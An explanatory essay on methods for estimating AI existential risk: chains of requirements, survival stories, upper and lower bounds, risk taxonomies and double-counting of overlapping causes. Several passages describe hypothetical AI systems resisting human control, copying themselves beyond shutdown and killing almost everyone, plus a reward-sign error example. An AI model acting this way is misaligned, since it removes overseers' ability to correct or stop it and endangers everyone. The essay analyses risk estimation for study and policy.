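Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten requirements and a 20 percent chance that humanity is highly competent about AI. If it is, it has a 95 percent chance of meeting each requirement; if not, it has a 40 percent chance. The overall chance of meeting any single requirement is 51 percent, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.12 percent. The correct chance of survival is about 12 percent, a hundred times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the cases where humanity is competent, so adding more requirements of the same kind would lower it only slowly. But the risk of catastrophe is still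 88 percent. The main disagreement is then about the 20 percent, which someone who thinks governments handled Covid-19 badly may consider too high.

Listing the requirements for survival also makes it easier to remember how many people might build a dangerous system. Lasting safety means that no developer anywhere deploys a system that seeks power in this way, including the developers that start late and care least about safety. If 20 developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all 20 avoid it is only 36 percent. A reader who imagines one company with one system may overlook this and think that Carlsmith's 65 percent for a trillion dollars of damage is already high.

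This is a good reason to consider very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises, but not to replace his question with "will humanity reach a safe and flourishing state?" Reaching that state also requires that people not misuse obedient AI or settle for a mediocre future. The chance of missing it will be higher than Carlsmith's 5 percent partly because missing it includes more kinds of failure.

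### Requirements can mislead in the other direction

Suppose the right probability of a good outcome is 90 percent. Somebody who wants it to look unlikely divides it into 24 requirements and asks a friend how likely each one is, assuming the earlier ones are met. The friend says 95 percent every time, which sounds confident. But 0.95 to the 24th power is 0.29, so the friend seems to believe there is a 71 percent chance of disaster. To get back to 90 percent, each answer would have to be about 99.6 percent, and hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they are 95 or 99.6 percent sure of something.

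All three errors of the multiple-stage fallacy can occur here, and they would make the estimated probability of survival too low. For instance, good management may not be necessary, because an excellent technical solution might make up for a badly run laboratory.

A similar argument would have wrongly concluded that computers could never learn to make pictures people like. A picture can go wrong in its hands, birds, colors or composition, and a program would have seemed unlikely to get them all right. Image generators work because these skills are not independent, and a system that learns some of them tends to learn the rest. This is only partly reassuring, because engineers had many attempts to improve on the terrible pictures that early image generators made. A bad picture does no harm, but people who list requirements for surviving superintelligence usually believe that some failures would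 leave nobody alive to try again.

Harms's parody in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* treats getting through each year as a requirement for survival, and its 63 percent chance of ruin depends on the yearly risk staying the same. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the total risk never reaches 10 percent. So survival only requires the yearly risk to fall fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. A single "reasonable" figure for a year like 2093 doesn't show whether it will.

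The choice between counting obstacles to disaster and counting obstacles to survival can also be fairly arbitrary. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed the gaps she saw in the usual argument for existential risk from superhuman AI. That argument starts from the claim that such systems will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed behavior is economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and systems with a little of it may develop more.

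If this claim is false and the most useful systems pursue goals only weakly, a step to disaster is missing. The world still isn't permanently safe, because somebody could build a strongly goal-directed system later, and that possibility is an obstacle to survival. A reader can turn the reasons for hope on Grace's list into reasons for fear by asking whether each hole would keep the world permanently safe, and can turn them back by asking how people might get around each obstacle. The number of items on either list is weak evidence about the probability of disaster, because many items share causes and a patient writer can always add more.

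### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives the safeguards version its fullest treatment. It begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The paper describes two main ways each premise could be false and calls these survival stories.

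They look ahead a few thousand years, much further than Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. They define destruction as human extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. AI taking political control doesn't count if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

In the first story, **technical plateau**, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, partly because AI systems may help improve their successors, and partly because the threat might not require superintelligence. Millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could be dangerous enough. Skeptics answer that language models will run out of human text to learn from, or that making them bigger won't teach them to plan. Even if that is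 true, it matters more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

The second is **cultural plateau**, in which humanity bans research that would make AI dangerously powerful. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits, and trust their rivals to give them up too. An accident might persuade them, but the likely accidents are too small to be convincing, and one that killed half of humanity is much less likely. The ban would then have to last. The Hindenburg disaster helped end the use of airships, but no such disaster has held back a technology for a thousand years.

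In the third story, **alignment**, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. Indifference would be enough, so the systems wouldn't have to be morally perfect. If they only wanted to explore space, they might leave people alone on Earth. But indifference may not protect people for long, because a company whose AI had flown off into space would build another that it could use. Systems with almost any goal could also compete with people for resources, or resist human attempts to control them.

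The fourth is **oversight**, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity. Oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years. For a 95 percent chance of lasting 2,000 years, the risk of failure could average no more than about 1 in 39,000 a year. Human supervisors, shutdown switches and lie detectors for AI probably all fail more often than that, and nobody has shown otherwise.

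One answer is that the risk could fall over time, because better AI could help people make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues consider this, but they expect safety and danger to alternate, with new abilities repeatedly arriving before the defenses against them. If that pattern never ends, the dangerous periods will eventually add up to a high chance of destruction. But if the later periods become shorter and less dangerous, the total chance may never become high.

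To turn the four stories into a P(doom), they multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails | all the others have failed)

They explain the conditioning with the example of a person stranded on an island, who can be rescued by a boat from either of two companies. If both send a boat, it doesn't matter which gets the credit. To work out the chance of rescue, the person must know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. Likewise, the formula needs no special treatment for a ban on research that would have failed anyway.

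Cappelen and colleagues work out what five imaginary people would conclude, rather than settling on their own credences for the four stories. The chances of success in this table are again conditional on the earlier stories failing.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
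| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

The alignment fan thinks the four stories fail with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The first two multiply to 0.72, so there is a 72 percent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Alignment fails in half of those cases, which leaves 36 percent. Oversight fails in 60 percent of that 36 percent, so the chance that all four stories fail is 21.6 percent.

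The pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine on each story. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99 percent and the pessimist's is 34.39 percent, so the optimist's is only about three times as high. The disagreement therefore looks much larger when comparing the chances of destruction than when comparing the chances of survival.

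### How much the 5 percent depends on four stories

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that even a person who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance has to be 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5 percent. They consider that a lot of confidence to place in stories with such serious problems.

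It is weaker than it sounds. If alignment has a 50 percent chance of working, and oversight has a 50 percent chance when alignment fails, the chance that at least one of them works is 75 percent. If each of the two plateaus has about a 55 percent chance, the chance of at least one is the required 80 percent. Someone who has no idea about any of the four stories, and so gives each one roughly even odds, will therefore arrive at a 5 or 6 percent chance that all four fail.

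That figure depends heavily on the number of stories. Suppose the moderate optimist splits alignment into two stories, as Bentham's Bulldog did: ordinary training may work, and better methods may work if it doesn't. If each has a 50 percent chance, the risk of destruction falls from 6.25 to 3.1 percent, though nothing about AI has changed. To keep alignment as a whole at 50 percent, the optimist would have to give each part only about 29 percent. With eight stories at even odds, the risk is 0.4 percent.

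Telling stories of survival instead of stories of destruction doesn't remove the old problem with chains. Cappelen and colleagues note that negating any premise in a chain published by the philosopher Leonard Dung in 2024 makes a survival story. Negating a survival story likewise makes a premise, so "all four stories fail" is a chain of four premises.

The change does affect who has to explain their view. A skeptic can call a story of destruction speculative without explaining how things will go well. A skeptic asked for a survival story has to choose one and defend it against the problems it faces. This may lead people to better credences, which would matter more than any improvement in the arithmetic.

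### Dung's upper and lower bounds

Dung welcomed the survival stories but thought the list might be incomplete. If humanity could survive in some other way, all four stories could fail without a catastrophe, and the estimate would be too high.

His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems that people don't oversee, some or all of which have bad goals. AI hasn't plateaued or been aligned in this world, but if one system tried to take over, the others might stop it. This would resemble the present human situation, in which no single person can destroy humanity and large groups who might want to would find it hard to coordinate.

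Cappelen and colleagues had called such a world a limiting case of oversight. Dung answers that if nobody thought about rival AI systems when choosing a number for oversight, the number will be too low even if the definition of oversight covers them. A fifth category for "all other ways to survive" has the same problem, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined.

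Dung therefore proposes using both methods. A chain of steps to disaster gives a lower bound on P(doom). Survival stories may miss other ways to survive, so they give an upper bound. The true probability should lie between the two, even though neither method covers every scenario. Considering more scenarios of both kinds should narrow the gap. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

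In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, and they are happy to add a fifth story about many AI systems. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. The host thinks of the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a canceled babysitter, and estimates how likely each one is. There could be other reasons, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for one that wasn't on the list.

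The comparison makes their list look stronger than it is, because people have experience with parties but none with living alongside superintelligence. Their discussion of the fifth story also covers only part of Dung's example, in which all the systems might be misaligned. They mostly consider worlds where aligned systems restrain misaligned ones, and they point to research on using weaker, trusted AI to supervise stronger AI.

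Their argument about the size of the error is stronger. If a missing story has a 20 percent chance of saving humanity after the other four have failed, the correct estimate is 80 percent of the original one. The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent becomes 5 percent, and the pessimist's 66 percent becomes 52. To cut an estimate in half, the missing story would need a 50 percent chance of success after the others had failed. Many powerful AI systems might provide that chance if they bargain with each other and some of them care about people. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the systems might fight instead, that aligned systems might be weaker because of the effort spent on making them safe, and that a misaligned minority might find it easy to kill everyone anyway.

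### When the bounds fail

The upper and lower bounds each hold only for someone who accepts the inputs. Even someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5.1 percent and the alignment fan's 21.6 percent can't conclude that the risk lies between 5 and 22 percent, because the two figures have different deadlines and some futures in which humans permanently lose power would count as a catastrophe for Carlsmith but not for Cappelen and colleagues.

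Another weakness of the upper bound is that it holds only if every world that counts as a success is safe. A survival story ends in survival by definition, but someone choosing a number for "alignment works" may not have considered the ways people could still die even if alignment works. This applies Dung's point about labels to disasters. Cappelen and colleagues mention that rivalry over AI could lead the United States and China into a nuclear war before anyone builds a powerful system, and a plateau would not protect against that. Whether such a war counts as destruction by AI depends on the definition, but for some questions it will.

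Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6 percent is a real example of the problem. Each of its five stages is a way to survive, so by Dung's reasoning the estimate should be an upper bound on the risk from misaligned AI. But Harms found ways that disaster could still happen in the worlds that Bentham's Bulldog had counted as safe.

The 2.6 percent also conflicts with Carlsmith's lower bound. The different time periods don't explain the conflict. Carlsmith stopped at 2070, while Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that he was thinking of any time up to the very distant future, and a longer period should make the risk higher. Dung's test therefore shows that the two sets of credences can't both be right. But it doesn't show which to change, and two people who disagree about how hard alignment is would probably have discovered their disagreement without it.

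The test is more useful for checking one person's beliefs, but it can miss the error it is most needed to catch. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, but tends to choose middling numbers, might give 50 percent to each of six steps and each of four safeguards. The lower bound is then 1.6 percent and the upper bound 6.25 percent. These bounds don't conflict, but the range between them excludes the person's actual belief of 20 percent. Both bounds are chances of disaster calculated by multiplying probabilities, so a tendency to choose 50 percent lowers both.

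Listing the requirements for survival instead makes catastrophe look more likely. If the same person names three things that are necessary for survival and gives each a 50 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is at least 87.5 percent. That is far above the upper bound of 6.25 percent, so some of the 50 percent estimates must be wrong.

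## What a list of risk categories claims

A risk list without probabilities avoids these problems because there is nothing to multiply. But it can be hard to tell what a person has agreed to by accepting such a list.

Suppose a teacher is taking thirty children to the beach, and the school makes her fill in a form listing everything that could go wrong. She writes that a child could drown, have an allergic reaction or get left behind. The head teacher agrees with every line and signs the form. Neither thinks any of this is likely, or they would cancel the trip.

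People who accept a list of AI risks agree that each one could happen and deserves some attention, without agreeing that it is likely. These are three separate claims, and a list can support one without supporting the others.

### Could happen, deserves attention, is likely

A list of risks supports the claim that a catastrophe could happen when it describes a believable route to each disaster. It doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, even to a reader who accepts every entry. For example, two readers might both accept the four sources of danger that Hendrycks and colleagues name, but one thinks each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and the other thinks each has a 20 percent chance. The total risk is then at most 0.004 percent for the first reader and at least 20 percent for the second.

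A list may also give reasons to think that a danger is growing, but a growing danger can still be unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that AI assistants could increase this number, and with it the risk of an engineered pandemic, by orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase would raise a yearly risk of one in a million to one in ten thousand, but would raise a yearly risk of one in a thousand to one in ten. To judge how likely such a pandemic is, the reader has to find the starting risk in another source.

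To get from "could happen" to "deserves attention", an argument needs a premise about what is at stake and how burdensome a precaution would be. Suppose there is 1 chance in 5,000 that a child on the trip has a severe allergic reaction, and the same chance that the tide carries off somebody's lunchbox. The teacher packs an adrenaline pen but no spare lunchbox, only because the stakes differ.

Hendrycks and colleagues supply this premise near the end of their paper. They write that nobody knows when the risks might become catastrophic, but that this uncertainty and how much humanity could lose make a convincing case for acting early. They add that very few people work on reducing the risks and that there are many ways to do so.

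When the possible loss is everyone alive, the argument depends almost entirely on this premise. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the risk negligible below 0.001 percent, but even a 0.001 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 deaths on average, which most people would pay something to prevent. Yet if every imaginable extinction deserved attention regardless of its probability, so would a threat to kill everyone from a man who says he is a wizard. "Could happen" therefore has to mean that the probability is above some minimum, even a very low one, and not just that the event is logically possible.

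When Hendrycks and colleagues consider whether the benefits of AI might justify the risks, they do claim that the chance of an existential catastrophe is above the 0.001 percent bar, and so too high for rapid development to be prudent. This is a claim about likelihood, although a modest one with so low a bar. The arguments within the four categories have to establish it, because naming the categories isn't enough.

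### Why risk managers list first and estimate later

Hendrycks and colleagues say their approach comes from risk management, where listing dangers and estimating them are separate tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a team of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes both tasks for AI. Risk identification means finding and describing dangers, with tools such as taxonomies, invented scenarios and rewards for people who report flaws. Risk analysis and evaluation means working out how large each risk is and whether it is acceptable, with tools such as tests of AI models, charts of likelihood against impact, and panels of experts.

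It makes sense to start with the list, because nobody can estimate a danger that they haven't thought of. Leaving out a danger can also be much worse than including an unnecessary one. A missing line on the teacher's form could lead to a death, which is far worse than a minute wasted on an extra line. And good estimates can come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense by Frola and Miller, who say that about 75 percent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety are made early in its development.

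The four-source list serves the same practical purpose by sorting dangers by cause, since people can intervene on causes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models to prevent intentional harm. They propose regulation and international cooperation to address the structural pressure of a race, and a better safety culture to address accidents. For the internal problem of systems with goals of their own, they think the response has to rely more on technical research than it does for the other three sources.

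The categories don't have to be equally likely, or even compatible. People could use AI to set up a dictatorship that lasts forever, or a rogue AI could kill everyone this century, but not both. A reader can still accept that each is possible, just as the teacher can list both sunstroke and a day of solid rain. It would be a mistake to read the list as a forecast, because at most one of two incompatible outcomes can be more likely than not. Someone who reads it that way may also assume that the four sources are about equally dangerous because each gets a chapter.

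### Gaps, overlaps and mixed levels

A good list of categories has no gaps or overlaps, so every case belongs in exactly one category. This makes the list a partition. A good list also describes all its categories at the same level.

The easiest mistake to make in a list of risks is to mix levels of description. Suppose the teacher's form lists drowning, the tide, and too few adults. Drowning is a harm, the tide is a cause, and a shortage of adults is a condition that makes many accidents more likely. This works as a checklist, since each line reminds her to do something different. But if the head teacher asks which of the three is most likely to kill a child, there is no sensible answer, because all three could contribute to the same death.

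The largest list of AI risks mixes different kinds of category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* introduces the AI Risk Repository, a public database that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describes this as sorting by effects, and some of the subdomains do name effects, such as environmental harm. But cyberattacks appear in a domain called "Malicious Actors", which names a kind of culprit, and competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency are mostly conditions that make other dangers worse.

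In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge all 24 subdomains of AI risk. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. By the study's definition, competition causes harm by making developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and the resulting harm may belong under another heading. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" 21.5 percent, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs both there and under weapons. Adding up the figures would therefore count some catastrophes more than once.

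The study measured severity by harms to people, such as deaths and financial losses, so experts struggled to rate one subdomain, the welfare of AI systems. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a judgment of the risk.

The four-source list mixes levels too. Malicious use and rogue AIs are about who does the damage, while a race is a situation that makes damage more likely. (Sometimes it is more than that. When companies gradually cede power to AI to keep up with their rivals, competition is the main cause.)

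Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, try to separate the causes of risk from the factors that amplify it. They name three causes. Misuse is deliberate harm by people, misalignment is AI pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions, and systemic risks arise from the way AI fits into society, without anyone intending the result. They then list "risk amplifiers" that make all of these more likely and more severe: races, accidents, corporate indifference, failures of cooperation, and the unpredictability of AI progress.

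This placement makes more sense for races, but it is odd for accidents. Grey and Segerie define an accident as a harm that involves neither human malice nor an AI knowingly acting against its developer's wishes. That makes accidents a separate cause of harm, one that doesn't clearly fit any of the three main categories. In one of their examples, OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training GPT-2, an early language model. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write text that was as offensive as possible. Grey and Segerie call this an accident, but it could also count as misalignment, since the model ended up pursuing the opposite of what its developers wanted.

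### A list with no gaps

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) was designed as a partition. It covers only omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans, and first separates unintentional omnicides from intentional ones. It then divides the intentional ones by who intended the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system.

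That gives five categories, all at the same level of description. Critch and Tsimerman remove overlaps by putting each case in the earliest category that fits. If a state and an AI system both set out to kill, the case goes under states. This works, but it leaves the AI category with only the cases where no human or human institution had that intent. The category's probability is therefore lower than the chance that an AI system tries to kill everyone.

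Some cases are still hard to sort. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an unintentional omnicide, robots take over the economy and then politics, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. The robots also kill human protesters "as pests", which sounds intentional. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if somebody means to kill some people and nearly everyone dies as a result. The story fits the unintentional category only because killing the protesters doesn't cause everyone else to starve.

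The list is also complete only within its chosen subject. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates. The list would also exclude a future in which AI permanently takes power but lets people live, although Carlsmith would call that an existential catastrophe.

A list can have no gaps and still be useless. "Tomorrow it will rain or it won't" covers every possibility, but it doesn't help as a forecast. The teacher could complete her form by adding a line that reads "anything else", but she would be no better prepared for the trip. In Critch and Tsimerman's list, the category "unintentional" is much like that line. They illustrate it with one story, but it also covers every other way that people could die without anyone intending it, including ways that nobody has imagined. Protecting farmland would help against the story they tell but might do nothing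 against the others.

A category like this makes an estimate more honest, because the probabilities of the five categories have to add up to the probability of omnicide. Anyone who wants a total has to give the unintentional category a number, and leaving it blank means giving it zero. The number may still be poor, for the reason Dung gave against a catch-all category of survival stories.

The MIT repository's second system classifies each risk by whether an AI or a human causes it, whether the result is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Each question can also be answered "Other", so every risk fits one of 27 combinations. But "Other" includes cases where the source was ambiguous or didn't specify an answer, so a risk can be put there because someone described it vaguely. A danger that none of the 74 frameworks mentions isn't in the repository at all.

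### What current lists say about likelihood

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is unusually clear about what its list claims. It discusses eight risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and notes that these categories overlap and leave things out. It also says that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean that it is "likely, severe, or requires policy action", so the list as a whole claims only that these risks could happen. Readers can't infer much from an omission either. The previous edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the new one omits them because its scope is narrower.

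These lists do assess the evidence for each risk. For instance, there is robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, including scams in which criminals clone the voice of a victim's relative. For dangers that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from theory, modeling exercises and laboratory studies. The strength of the evidence is separate from the likelihood of harm, because a danger with little evidence may still turn out to be large, and strong evidence can show that a danger is small.

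The section on loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, contains all three claims. It says that for this to happen, systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. It reports that some experts think this is likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe, which is the premise about stakes again, while others consider it implausible. The section doesn't take a side or give a probability.

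The MIT repository sorts risks in two ways, neither of which takes likelihood into account. The database links each risk to "supporting evidence", but this consists of quotations and page numbers from the framework that mentions the risk, so it shows that somebody described the danger, not that the danger is real.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, because several frameworks may describe the same risk in different words. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) counted over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, and the total has since passed 1,700. AI may well have become more dangerous in the meantime, but the repository would have grown anyway as its editors added frameworks.

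Grey and Segerie grade severity instead. Their scale runs from harms to individuals and communities, through catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, to existential risks. They give no probabilities for misuse, misalignment or systemic risks. An appendix collects overall estimates of P(doom) from well-known people, and Grey and Segerie conclude from these that the scenarios deserve serious attention. It is reasonable to add estimates that the list lacks, but the conclusion is then supported by the estimates and not by the list. The estimates also don't show which of the three causes these people are worried about.

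### Is it honest to leave the numbers out?

A critic could complain that such lists persuade by the number of dangers they include. A reader who reads about two dozen dangers, several of them with frightening stories, may conclude that disaster is probable. The writer never said so and never has to defend it. If the critic shows that one entry is far-fetched, the writer can point to the others.

The reply is that nobody has a reliable probability for each category. Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and no past AI catastrophe of this size to learn from. The estimates they collect range from the investor Marc Andreessen's 0 percent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent. A writer who made up a figure for each category would be implying knowledge they don't have.

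This is a good reason not to print "7 percent" next to "malicious use", but a weaker reason to say nothing about which dangers are more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues consider some of their catastrophes more likely than others, so they could presumably have ranked a few without percentages. A wide range would also be more informative than no estimate. Carlsmith's range of about 0.1 to 40 percent is very wide, but it still excludes an estimate of one in a million.

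The reply also works only for writers whose conclusions don't need a probability estimate. It works for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says plainly that listing a risk doesn't make it likely. It mostly works for Critch and Tsimerman too. They want to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?", and they hope the answers will build support for prevention. Their scenarios only have to be plausible for that, not probable. The reply works less well for Hendrycks and colleagues, who call the chance of an existential catastrophe too high without giving a figure.

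Adding numbers doesn't always make a list less misleading. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave their estimates anonymously over three rounds, and could revise them after seeing each other's reasons. If organizations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. That sounds far more alarming than the bare list. But "catastrophic" in this study can mean a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a civilization. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. (By the thresholds the study summarizes, a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic", so the scale itself has a gap.)

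Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10 percent line. The study did not ask the experts to estimate the risk of extinction, and a reader who remembers only "18 out of 24" will probably overestimate what they said about it.

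## Catastrophes with several causes and the danger of counting them twice

Suppose two companies are racing to release the most capable AI system. The trailing company skips a month of safety checks to catch up. Its new system has goals that nobody intended, which the checks would have revealed. After the release, the system copies itself onto computers around the world, where nobody can shut it down, and eventually it kills almost everyone.

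This catastrophe belongs in three of the four categories that Hendrycks and colleagues use. The competition is an AI race, skipping the checks is an organizational risk, and the system is a rogue AI. They form a mixed cause, meaning a set of causes from different categories that together produce one catastrophe. Anyone who gives each category a probability and adds them up will count this catastrophe three times.

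### How much the overlap can matter

Suppose someone estimates, for each category, the chance of a catastrophe in which it plays a part. They give misuse 3 percent, races 4 percent, organizational failure 3 percent and rogue AI 5 percent. (These numbers are invented.) What is the chance of a catastrophe involving at least one of the four?

The sum is 15 percent, which is right only if the categories never overlap. If they are independent, the answer is:

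1 − 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 14.2 percent

The difference is small because the calculation treats the two causes as independent, which puts the chance that both a race and a rogue AI play a part at only 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2 percent. Independence is a strange assumption here, because in the story the race leads to the skipped checks that let the system escape.

The total could be as low as 5 percent, the largest figure for any single category, if every catastrophe in the other three categories also involves a rogue AI.

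To find the total exactly, we need to know the overlaps. If races and rogue AI both play a part in 2.5 percent of possible futures, the chance of a catastrophe involving either is 4 + 5 − 2.5, or 6.5 percent. For three categories, the rule is:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

The last term is easy to forget. Adding the three categories counts the story of the two companies three times, and subtracting the three pairs removes it three times, so it must be added back once. Suppose organizational failure overlaps with races in 2 percent of futures and with rogue AI in another 2 percent, and all three occur together in 1.5 percent, which is included in the figure for each pair. The total for these three categories is then 4 + 3 + 5 − 2 − 2.5 − 2 + 1.5, or 7 percent. If a third of the misuse catastrophes are already included in that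 7 percent, misuse adds 2 percentage points, and the total for all four categories is 9 percent.

This method, called inclusion–exclusion, becomes impractical as the number of categories grows. Four categories have 11 possible overlaps, and the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository have almost 17 million. A rougher method is to divide the sum by the number of categories that an average catastrophe falls into. Someone who thinks a typical catastrophe falls into two of the four categories can halve the sum of 15 percent to get 7.5 percent.

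### Where the error comes in

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a race in one chapter and a rogue AI in another, though both chapters could describe the same disaster. This isn't double-counting, because a list without probabilities has nothing to add. But a reader who guesses a probability for each chapter and adds the guesses would count that disaster twice.

Surveys that ask about each category separately make it easy to count the same catastrophe twice. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the experts put 18 risks at 10 percent or more each. These figures add up to at least 180 percent, which can't be a probability but does mean that the experts expect, on average, at least 1.8 of these risks to play a part in a catastrophe. Likewise, they put competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent and dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent, which implies only that the chance of at least one of the two playing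 a part is between 21.5 and 38.1 percent.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that many entries in the MIT repository overlap. Measuring danger by the number of entries therefore also counts some risks more than once.

Expected losses are easier to add than probabilities. If the expected losses from a possible cyberattack are $2 billion for hospitals and $3 billion for banks, the expected total is $5 billion, even though the same attack hits both. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that the losses don't have to be independent to be added this way, but each must be counted only once. The estimates also have to allow for interactions, since hospitals may lose more if the banks are down. Adding expected losses is little help for extinction, because the deaths listed under different risks are largely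 those of the same people.

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss nearly the same four sources of danger as Hendrycks and colleagues, but don't add them up into a total because the four can overlap and nobody has measured how they depend on each other.

### Races, leaks and lost control

Hendrycks and colleagues know that their categories interact, and they give examples near the end of their paper. In one, a race leads a company to save money on information security, and one of its AI systems leaks to someone who wants to do harm. This catastrophe also fits three categories (races, organizational risks and malicious use), but rogue AI isn't one of them.

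In another example, which resembles the story of the two companies, a research team with a poor safety culture is under pressure from a race and mistakes progress in general capabilities for progress in safety. This mistake speeds up development and intensifies the race, which leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. Eventually the team releases one that nobody can control. A further example is an arms race that puts AI in charge of powerful weapons. A loss of control would then be deadlier, though perhaps no more likely.

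A race that only makes other dangers worse fits poorly with the paper's conclusion, which calls all four categories "proximate causes", meaning the causes closest to the harm. In the leak example, the proximate cause is the person who misuses the system, and the race comes two steps earlier.

Some categories overlap by definition. The chapter on malicious use covers people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents, and those agents would also be rogue AIs.

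### Ways to count each catastrophe once

Several methods avoid double-counting, but each has a drawback. The table applies three counting rules to the invented figures for races, organizational failure and rogue AI. The correct total for these figures is 7 percent.

| Put each catastrophe in | Race | Organizational failure | Rogue AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every category that fits | 4% | 3% | 5% | 12% |
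| The category of its nearest cause | 1% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| The first category that fits, starting with races | 4% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

Assigning each catastrophe to its nearest cause is simple, and it puts the story of the two companies under rogue AI. But it makes races look almost harmless, because their figure falls from 4 percent to 1 even though they still play a part in just as many catastrophes. People can also disagree about which cause is nearest. If the company had knowingly released a dangerous system, some would blame the company rather than the system.

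A partition avoids double counting if it has a clear rule for hard cases, such as Critch and Tsimerman's rule of using the earliest category that fits. But the figures then depend on the order of the categories. Rogue AI gets 5 percent if it comes first and 2 percent if it comes last, so a reader who doesn't know the rule could easily misread the table.

A partition can sort outcomes by something other than cause. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into those that follow a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that happen without one, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe, a 30 percent chance that it leads to an existential outcome, and a 2 percent chance of an existential outcome without it. The total is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.02, or 5 percent. This sum counts no outcome twice, even one with several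 causes, but it doesn't show which causes matter most.

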